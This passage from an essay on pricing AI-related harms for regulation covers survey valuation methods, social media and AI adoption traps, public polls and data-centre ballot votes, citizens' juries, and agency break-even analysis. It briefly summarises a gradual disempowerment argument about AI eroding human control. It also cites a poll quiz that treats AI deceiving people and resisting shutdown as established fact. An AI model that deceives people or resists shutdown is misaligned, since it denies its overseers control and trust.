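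When researchers can sell a good, they can test whether people will pay what they said they would. Desvousges and colleagues cite three experiments with deer-hunting permits, in which survey answers exceeded actual payments by 33 per cent, by 25 per cent and not at all. Another experiment, with strawberries, found no significant difference between what people said and what they paid. These results are encouraging, but the hunters and shoppers had probably bought similar things before. Nobody has bought the right to a human judge or to a country free from AI rule, so researchers cannot check survey answers about those against sales.

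Economists still disagree about how much more people must offer before a survey passes. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, disputed another team's use of the panel's standard more than twenty years after the panel reported. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their basic analysis gave an ambiguous result. Carson's evidence is enough to reject the claim that people always ignore quantity. It gives less support to using a survey to choose between a strict rule and a slightly stricter one, because that choice also depends on how much more people would pay.

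Survey results also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay for something or what they would demand to give it up, a gap Kelman noted. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people demanded about seven times what they would pay, and about ten times for goods they do not normally buy in shops. A survey could therefore value human review of benefit claims at $1 billion or $10 billion, depending on whether it treats the review as something claimants already have. The NOAA panel recommended asking what people would pay because that gives the more cautious figure.

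### Values that people say have no price

Some people who refuse to name a price may think it wrong even to consider one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied this reaction in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They used the term taboo trade-off for an exchange between a value people hold sacred, such as a child's life, and an ordinary one, such as money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a young boy's liver transplant and saving the hospital $1 million. In another version, he had to choose between the boy and another child who also needed a transplant. The researchers also varied whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

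Participants respected the administrator for thinking hard about which child to save, but thought worse of him for hesitating between Johnny and the money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. This may explain some of the hostility towards officials who put a price on life. It does not show that those officials make worse decisions, and people who condemn a fictional administrator may still accept such trade-offs in their own lives. In a 2003 review, Tetlock reported that some opponents of organ sales softened their opposition when told that the sales would save lives and poor patients would get help to buy organs.

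Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, tried to count people whose objections no benefit could outweigh. They surveyed Americans in 2013 and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Their main question was whether the government should prohibit the genetic engineering of plants and animals no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. After excluding people who contradicted themselves, they classified 64 per cent of the rest as opponents and 71 per cent of those opponents as absolute, so absolute opponents made up about 45 per cent of the people classified.

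They asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, the practice that troubled Sam in Posner and Sunstein's example, and 72 per cent were absolutely opposed. Inbar, Scott and Rozin later surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. Among opponents, 93 per cent in France and 87 per cent in Germany said the risks and benefits did not matter to them. If these people meant what they said, an average payment cannot represent their view, because no amount would be enough.

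In the 2013 survey, absolute opponents also felt more disgust at genetically modified food, averaging 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after Scott and colleagues accounted for people's views of the risks and benefits. They concluded that evidence would not change many opponents' minds.

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. Among the supposedly absolute opponents, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. People who thought the food more dangerous condemned it more strongly, so their moral judgements did not appear independent of harm. In *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected both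 their argument and their statistics.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), by Edward Royzman and colleagues, argues that the question is a poor measure of absolute opposition, and that most opponents are worried about safety and see little benefit. A person who believes genetically modified food causes cancer may ignore the instruction to imagine minor risks and answer that it should be illegal. Jonathan Baron, who helped develop this kind of question, had already found with Sarah Leshner in 2000 that people often accepted exceptions to their absolute values when asked to think of counterexamples.

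The criticism is convincing about the percentages, because respondents could agree with a strong statement without giving up any real benefit. But some opponents may still be absolute, and an objection that allows exceptions can still be a moral one. The dispute also matters for Posner and Sunstein's rule that agencies should ignore payments based on factual mistakes. Better information might remove much of the objection if opponents mainly fear for their health, but it would change little if most of them are truly absolute.

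### When people would pay to lose a product

Prices can mislead even when people answer carefully and have real money at stake. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment with US college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked how much money students would need to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed online. A computer would generate an offer, and students could qualify for the study and receive that offer only if they had said they would accept less, so a student who exaggerated risked losing an offer they would have accepted. The researchers then described a shutdown across the student's university and asked how much students would need to be paid to leave if others had been asked to leave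 too. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students leave together.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they needed when other students were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participating students to leave | $24 | $6 |
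| Share of users who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

These answers are consistent because they compare different things. A student who leaves alone misses what friends are doing online, but when everyone leaves, there is less to miss. Bursztyn and colleagues express the difference in a formula:

value of using the product = value of its existence − value of being left out

Using the averages for TikTok, being left out must be worth −$79:

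$55 = −$24 − (−$79)

The student needs $55 to quit TikTok alone because being left out is much worse than staying, but would still be $24 better off if nobody on campus used the app. Economists who measure only individual prices would conclude that TikTok benefits its users by $55. That figure has the wrong sign for a law affecting everyone, because it counts the loss of TikTok as a cost to students who would pay to be rid of it.

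The same method gave a different result for map apps. Users still wanted substantial payments if everyone was to give up the apps, so the students were not merely hostile to technology. People who did not use TikTok had even more reason to want it gone, and 83 per cent of them would pay to have it shut down.

The deactivation study's sample was far from typical, because only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. A four-week break also differs from a ban. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 33 per cent of TikTok users wanted to live in a world without it, although 60 per cent would pay for the break. The experiment also promised to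 compensate the other students, which a ban would not normally do.

Some members of the team have since founded a company that helps groups take breaks from social media. For adults, they favour narrower policies than a ban, such as limits on features designed to make non-users feel excluded.

### The same problem with AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for a similar trap among parents of teenagers. In an experiment, they offered 993 American parents a three-month subscription to an advanced AI model, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Parents said how much they would pay if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount they would pay rose by more than 60 per cent from the lowest level to the highest.

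Half the parents also read about a study in which students who had used AI without restrictions did almost 20 per cent worse in a later mathematics test taken without it. This made them much more pessimistic about the effect of AI on children's skills, but did not change how much they were willing to pay. It did make more of them prefer a world in which no students could use AI (57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of the other parents).

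The experiment suggests that many parents bought AI because they feared their children would fall behind, while wishing that nobody's child had it. An official who looked only at sales would miss this and conclude that the warning had not affected parents. However, parents expressed their preference for a ban only in answer to a survey question, and the researchers did not ask them or the teenagers what they would pay for one.

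This affects how legislators should read estimates of AI's benefits. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,000 US adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. It estimates that users would need an average of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The median was only about $11. The average was much higher because a minority wanted very large sums, and 12 per cent turned down even $500.

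Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their figure leaves out effects on other people. If workers use chatbots mainly to keep up with colleagues who use them, part of the $172 billion is the value they place on not falling behind, and a limit on everyone would cost them less than the figure implies. If they use chatbots to find things out, as they use maps, there may be no trap. Both motives are plausible, since nearly half the respondents used chatbots for work and 83 per cent used them to look for information.

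People can also misjudge what a product does to them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and had more social contact, even though 84 per cent of participants had mostly used ChatGPT for productive tasks rather than company. Users who do not expect that effect cannot account for it when they name a price. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be among people who would refuse $40 a week, or if everyone stopped at once.

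### Harm to society and changing preferences

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha gives a reason why adding up individual losses may never capture some harms. In *Beyond the Individual: Governing AI's Societal Harm* (2021), she distinguishes harm to a person, harm to a group, and harm to an interest of society as a whole, such as democracy or the rule of law. A face-recognition system that wrongly identifies a man as a thief harms him. If it makes the same mistake with many people of his race, it also harms them as a group. If police use it so widely that people become afraid to attend protests, that harms society even if the system never misidentifies anyone.

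Smuha identifies three obstacles to addressing this kind of harm through individual complaints. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and they may not care about losses that fall mainly on others. These obstacles would also affect surveys, because respondents cannot price an effect they have not noticed and may round a tiny loss down to zero. To get around the limits of individual complaints, Smuha looks to environmental law, where citizens can often obtain information and challenge harmful projects without proving a personal injury. She explains who should be able to object, but not how a court could determine how serious the damage to democracy is.

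*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how societal harm could become catastrophic without a sudden AI takeover. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This dependence gives people influence, even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does more of the work, institutions will have less need for people and less reason to serve them. Each company that replaces its staff may be acting sensibly, since it would otherwise lose business to a rival, but together these decisions could lead to a permanent loss of human control that hardly anyone wanted.

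The paper presents an argument and historical comparisons rather than an experiment, and it cannot establish how likely this outcome is. Voters might tax AI companies and keep their influence even if few people had jobs. But if the argument is right, willingness to pay becomes a less useful measure as the harm gets worse. People who lost their wages could pay less to recover their influence, so the measured value of self-government would fall because they were poorer.

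AI could also change what people want. Suppose each resident of a town would now pay $100 a year to keep elected councillors in charge of the budget. The council hands the budget to software anyway, and twenty years later each resident would pay only $2 a year to take it back. The software may have worked well, and residents may have learned that their fears were mistaken. Or few of them may remember how a council meeting worked, and the software may have shaped the news they read about it. Both figures may be honest, but they can't show which explanation is true. An analyst who uses today's $100 ignores what residents may learn, while one who uses the later $2 lets the technology influence the estimate of what limiting it would have been worth.

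Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that preferences stay the same. That is reasonable for a rule about soot, since breathing dirty air does not normally make people like it. It is much less safe for systems that talk with their users every day and may change what they want. Legislators could still compare what people want before and after using a system, but they would need reasons for trusting one set of preferences over the other.

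### Paying to reduce the risk from AI

Some published figures for willingness to pay to avoid AI catastrophe, such as Jones's $100,000 a person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, come from calculations rather than from asking people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an imaginary planner who acts for everyone's benefit. In one set of scenarios, the planner would give up at least 70 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster than in those scenarios, the planner either refuses to build the AI or would give up almost everything to avoid the danger. These figures follow from the models' assumptions and are not evidence that people would vote for such sacrifices.

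A survey could ask people directly what they would pay to avoid harm from AI, but the experience with surveys about birds suggests caution. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about small health risks in 1999 and found that people usually offered too little extra for larger reductions in risk. Suppose one group would pay $100 for a law that cut their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, while another would pay the same $100 for a cut of 1 in 1,000,000. The first answer implies a value of $1 million for a statistical life and the second implies $100 million. A researcher who asked only one group would not discover this inconsistency.

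In another test, modeled on the social media experiment, researchers could ask some people what they would pay for a safer AI model for themselves, and others what they would pay for a law requiring every developer to make its models safer. Having a safer model gives a person almost no protection from a virus that someone else designs with a dangerous one, so a low price for the safer model would be little evidence of how much people value the law.

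## Polls, ballots and citizens' assemblies on limits to AI

People can also say what the law should be without naming a price. Pollsters ask them whether AI is developing too fast or whether governments should ban some of it. In November 2026, people in ten US states voted on local limits to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Such polls and ballots treat people as citizens, in Sagoff's sense, and people may answer differently than they would as consumers.

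The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent thought it was good for society and 57 per cent thought it was bad. Some 62 per cent saw a high risk of a diffuse harm, that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The extinction figure may understate concern, because someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent might not call it high but still find it unacceptable.

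### Support for a ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, and Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, among the early signers. By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed.

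Three days earlier, the institute had published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Then 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

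The full results, in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30 per cent chose "never". The other 34 per cent or so would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, so a little over half of the support for stopping depends on the danger. Some who chose "never" may object in principle, but others may doubt that anyone could prove it safe. Respondents also rated possible reasons not to develop it. Extinction and loss of control each scored 66 per cent, while the replacement of human decision-making and the concentration of power each scored 65 per cent. Reasons to do with self-government therefore scored about as high as reasons to do with survival, although scores this close may mean that worried people agreed with every reason on the list.

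Other pollsters have found majorities for slowing AI down, but results vary with the question. The figures below come from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

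| Proposal | Pollster, sample and date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | Verasight, 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| Slower AI development | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, September 2026 | 55% | 13% |
| A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% | 25% |
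| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, instead of no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, instead of mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, same survey | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows matter most for a legislator because they show that support for the same ban falls from 63 to 21 per cent when people can choose mandatory standards instead. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group and recruited respondents from opt-in panels, but neither fact explains a 42-point drop within one survey. Many people who tell pollsters they support a ban seem to be objecting to a lack of rules. Data for Progress asked about a single bill that combined a pause with a ban, so its 68 per cent does not show how many would support the ban alone.

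Questions about China have a similar effect. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September 2026 thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI altogether. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose that same month, 73 per cent said safe and responsible development was more important, while 23 per cent chose staying ahead of other countries. Many Americans apparently want the United States to lead in AI but would give up that lead if safety required it.

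Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the preference for safety with a method that depends less on the wording of a single question. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent. That gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on the other two features, but much smaller than a 73 to 23 split. The preference was weakest in India and China, and was not statistically significant in China.

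The general wish for more caution about AI is well established, at least in the United States, and predates the alarms of 2026. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 survey in which 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. In October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but the question mentioned no trade-offs, so the answers don't show what people would give up for that control.

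### Objections that better AI would not remove

Majority support for caution does not show how many people object to AI on moral grounds. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate moral objections from doubts about how well AI works. They asked 2,357 US adults to rate a selection of jobs from a list of 940. Participants rated each job twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the work better than people and at lower cost.

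Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that the share of occupations the public was willing to automate rose from 30 to 58 per cent when the AI was better. Another 12 per cent stayed off limits because people found it morally repugnant for a machine to do the work. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives scores for some occupations on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Administrative law judges and hearing officers scored 5.62, which suggests that many people would share a defendant's objection to being sentenced by software, however accurate.

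*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most opponents said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. A version of the abstract names AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI as the uses where most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. As with the surveys on genetically modified food, people may not believe the benefits they are asked to imagine. The researchers later gave some participants a grading task in which using AI would help them. People with stronger moral objections used it less, even to their own detriment. This behavior is better evidence than a survey answer, though the participants gave up far less than a patient would by refusing a better treatment.

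Moral concerns also help explain which uses people reject. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 US adults about a selection from 100 ways of using or treating AI. Participants said whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then how acceptable it was. Risk and benefit explained 69.6 per cent of the variation in average acceptability. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4 per cent.

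An analyst who measured only perceived risks and benefits would therefore miss part of what people object to. The figures probably exaggerate how well these qualities predict acceptability, because people who already dislike a use may attribute every bad quality to it. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities explained 46.6 per cent of the variation in acceptability. Defenders of pricing can point out that risk and benefit accounted for most of the predictive power. The least acceptable use, letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, would also fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 94 per cent called it risky and only 8 per cent saw any benefit.

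Survey research on autonomous weapons shows how hard it is to tell whether a moral objection is absolute. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures moral opposition by whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could agree with that and still accept an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The paper acknowledges that identifying such people would require questions that vary how well the weapon performs and how many civilians it harms.

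On this evidence, objections that no benefit would outweigh mostly concern a few uses of AI, especially care, worship, judging and companionship. They give a legislature more reason to keep humans in those roles than to restrict AI in general.

### The data-centre votes

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development, and that citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of them. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the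 vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

These votes deserve more weight than a poll because they changed the law and communities may lose investment and tax revenue as a result. But the measures mostly concern the data centre buildings. Many cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for a period such as 180 days. A Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) bans for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban applies whatever the centre is used for, so it would not cover one that trained a dangerous model with less water.

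Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and the one such respondent quoted wanted better regulation and proof of safety, which is not an absolute moral objection.

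Distrust of AI may still matter more to opponents of data centres than they mention. In an exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. The AI Policy Institute also found that support for a local ban fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow rules on safety, security, transparency and retraining for workers. Those rules would not save water or lower bills, so some of the people who switched must have cared about what the AI systems did, unless they just preferred whatever sounded like a compromise.

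AI's importance to voters is also uncertain. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) interprets this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. Because the question combined AI with data centres, however, a voter angry about electricity prices and one afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. NBC also asked which issue was most important, and the answers listed in the Romanian newspaper Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, led by the economy at 39 per cent and the state of democracy at 32 per cent, add up to 100 per cent without AI. The new Congress can fairly claim public support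 for acting on AI, but the election results do not show which limits voters want.

### What people decide after hearing evidence

Most people answer a poll within minutes, and many know little about the subject. The Future of Life Institute tested its respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with the lowest scores. This may not mean that knowledge increases concern, because the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and people who had read about AI's dangers would score well on it. By contrast, 52 per cent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. They know the technology better than most people, and many also have a financial interest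 in it.

Citizens' juries try to inform people before they vote on an issue. Organisers choose a small group to resemble the public, and its members hear from experts, question them and discuss the issue before voting. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues held two such juries in Britain, with 18 people each, and reported the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Over five days the jurors considered AI systems that would diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, screen job applicants and help decide whether offenders should go to rehabilitation. For each task they chose among three systems, and the more accurate systems were worse at explaining their decisions.

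The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. For jobs and criminal justice, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because rejected applicants could learn from explanations, which would also help people discover bias. They weighed accuracy against a person's claim to be given reasons without putting a price on either.

The jurors' medical verdict contrasts with a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), in which most Americans wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI was proven more accurate. The jurors may have first reacted the same way, then changed their minds after thinking about patients who would die from a wrong diagnosis. But the two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions, since a doctor can still check a system that is hard to understand. The juries also had no comparison group that voted without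 the hearings, so their results don't show how much the evidence changed people's minds.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a larger exercise on chatbots, with online discussions among 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know that they are talking to AI. Meta makes such chatbots and helped to organise the event, so a legislature should want a similar result from an independent body before relying on this one. Still, the participants' condition is much milder than the complete rejection of AI companions that some survey respondents express.

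Neither exercise covered whether governments should ban superintelligence. A legislature could put that question to its own jury, with witnesses on extinction, medical cures and competition with China. The jurors would need the option of mandatory safety standards as well as a ban, since including that option reversed the result in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

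## How agencies have written rules for harms they could not price

Jurors and voters can choose a limit on AI without pricing the harm that the limit would prevent. Federal officials have less freedom to do this, and they have had to deal with unpriced harms in rules on prisons, public toilets, minerals and cars.

### Break-even analysis

The usual method is break-even analysis. Officials calculate a threshold, then judge whether the unpriced benefit reaches it:

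required benefit per case = cost not covered by priced benefits ÷ number of cases

The Justice Department used this method in 2010 for a rule requiring more space in public toilets for people who use wheelchairs. According to Posner and Sunstein, the department estimated that the average user would save five and a half minutes per visit. It valued that time at a little under $10 an hour, for a total benefit of $900 million. This total left out much of the point of the rule, which was that people would no longer have to ask for help using a toilet. The department called this benefit dignity and did not price it.

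For single toilets with doors that open outwards, the department found that costs exceeded the priced benefits by $32.6 million a year. It expected disabled people to use these toilets about 677 million times a year:

$32.6 million ÷ 677 million = about 5 cents a visit

Few people would say that avoiding humiliation is worth less than 5 cents. Where doors open inwards, the gap was only $19.1 million a year, but it was spread over far fewer visits, about 8.7 million. Dignity and independence had to be worth about $2.20 a visit to close it, which is still easy to accept. The department adopted both requirements.

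Posner and Sunstein call this far better than no analysis, but think the department should have tried to estimate what people would pay. A survey would have added little here. Officials did not need an exact value for dignity, and with a threshold of 5 cents, even a badly inflated answer would probably not have changed the decision.

The department's 2012 rule against prison rape posed a different problem. Officials had a value for preventing one case, but did not know how many cases the rule would prevent. They therefore calculated the number it had to prevent:

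required number of cases = cost ÷ value of preventing one case

One survey implied that the public would pay about $310,000 to prevent the rape of an adult. Estimates based on legal compensation were higher, at about $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile. Using these values, the department concluded that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented 1,671 of the 209,400 cases of sexual abuse in prisons each year, or 0.8 per cent.

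The survey had asked about victims outside prison. The department considered the objection that people might care less about prisoners, but refused to lower the figure for that reason. Officials therefore made the most important moral judgement themselves when they decided that the rape of a prisoner matters as much as the rape of anyone else.

The $310,000 figure made the rule easier to defend, but it is hard to tell whether it made the rule stricter. Congress had already required national standards and forbidden any that would impose substantial additional costs on prisons. A low threshold for the whole rule doesn't show whether each part is worthwhile, or whether a tougher version would be better. Officials can learn that only by repeating the calculation for each extra requirement.

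### Rules with a benefit left unpriced

The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that its 2012 rule on conflict minerals would cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at first and another $207 million to $609 million a year. The rule required them to disclose whether their products contained such minerals. The commission said it could not readily quantify the benefits, and it did not use break-even analysis.

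Officials did not know whether the disclosure rule would save any lives in Congo, let alone what peace there was worth in dollars. For the rule to work, shoppers would have to notice the disclosures and buy different products, companies would have to change suppliers, and armed groups would have to lose enough money to stop fighting. The rule might also hurt honest miners if companies stopped buying from the region altogether. Given this uncertainty, calculating how many lives the rule had to save to break even would have been of little use.

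The commission could still have tried to find out how much American consumers valued the information. At the top of the range, the yearly cost was about $2.50 for each of some 240 million adults. Posner and Sunstein suggest using surveys or asking companies how many sales they expected to lose. They add that if the information leads a shopper to pay $20 more for a phone without conflict minerals, an analyst should subtract that $20 from its value to the shopper.

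The commission went ahead because Congress had ordered the rule and, in the commission's view, had already decided that the costs were justified. That was a good reason to have a rule but gave little guidance on what the details should be. Manufacturers wanted an exemption for trivial amounts of the minerals, but the commission refused. Posner and Sunstein argue that if the benefits were low, the commission should have issued the weakest version the statute allowed.

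The Department of Transportation's 2014 rule on rear visibility, which in practice requires cameras in new cars, is the clearest case in which an unpriced benefit mattered. The department estimated a cost of at least $546 million a year and priced the benefits at less than $400 million. It also cited parents' wish to protect their children from cars reversing over them, but did not price it. If the gap was $200 million, each of the country's roughly 35 million families with children would have to value that protection at about $6 a year to close it. The department issued the rule anyway, three years after Congress's deadline.

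These examples show that agencies can take dignity and parental love seriously without pricing them precisely. They are weaker evidence of what an agency does when it can choose whether to act, because Congress had told each of these agencies to act. Sunstein headed OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, when the Justice Department issued its two rules, so his favourable account of them is partly a defence of his own office's work.

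### How a missing figure can become a zero

A missing benefit is more dangerous when officials want to weaken a rule. The EPA announced its new policy in a January 2026 air-pollution rule for gas turbines, which generate electricity for the grid and for some data centres. The rule tightened limits on nitrogen oxides for some new turbines and relaxed them for large, efficient ones that run less than half the time. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles.

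EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) puts the cost of the tighter limits at $19.4 million and the savings from the looser ones at between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, at a 3 per cent discount rate. It therefore describes the rule as cost saving, but it assigns no dollar value to health effects. The agency's estimates of the total change in emissions to 2032 range from a cut of about 765 tons to an increase of about 220 tons, so a dollar figure for health would probably have been small and might have favoured the rule.

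The policy matters more for larger rules. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that it covers every proposal from the EPA's air office. In 2024, the EPA said that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, according to Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). The agency gives uncertainty as its reason for the change. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the agency says it still considers health and will price it again once its models meet rigorous standards.

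Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades, with the approval of expert panels. Like McCabe, they note that industry's costs are uncertain too, partly because companies find cheaper ways to comply. Hubbell led the team that developed the EPA's software for valuing clean air, so he has a stake in the old method, but readers can see in the turbine analysis that the agency applied its doubts only to the benefits. The analysis spends only a few lines on the uncertainty in costs and still gives them in dollars.

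Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, thinks the EPA used to exaggerate the benefits of reducing fine particles, but she agrees that ignoring those benefits is not acceptable. In *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles*, she recommends more research on which particles do the harm, and values that reflect how many years of life a rule adds.

In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and said the repeal would save up to $310 billion (EPA, 2026). The agency had projected that the limits would prevent 1,200 early deaths in 2035 alone and bring $120 billion in health benefits through 2047, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more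 than double the EPA's claimed savings, or over $620 billion.

The two health estimates cover different periods and make different assumptions, including about electricity demand. If we count health effects but not climate damage, the repeal passes a cost-benefit test with the older estimate and fails with the newer one. This serious disagreement is a good reason to publish a range, but it does not support a value of zero.

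The missing figure may not have changed the outcome, since the administration wanted to repeal the limits anyway. The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) reports that the legal case for repeal rested largely on the technology, cost and feasibility of the 2024 standards. But officials can more easily announce a saving when they don't have to subtract the value of the lives lost. Richard Revesz, a legal scholar who ran OIRA under Joe Biden, says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that the turbine rule looks good only because the EPA ignored the harm to health.

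### What AI rules would cost

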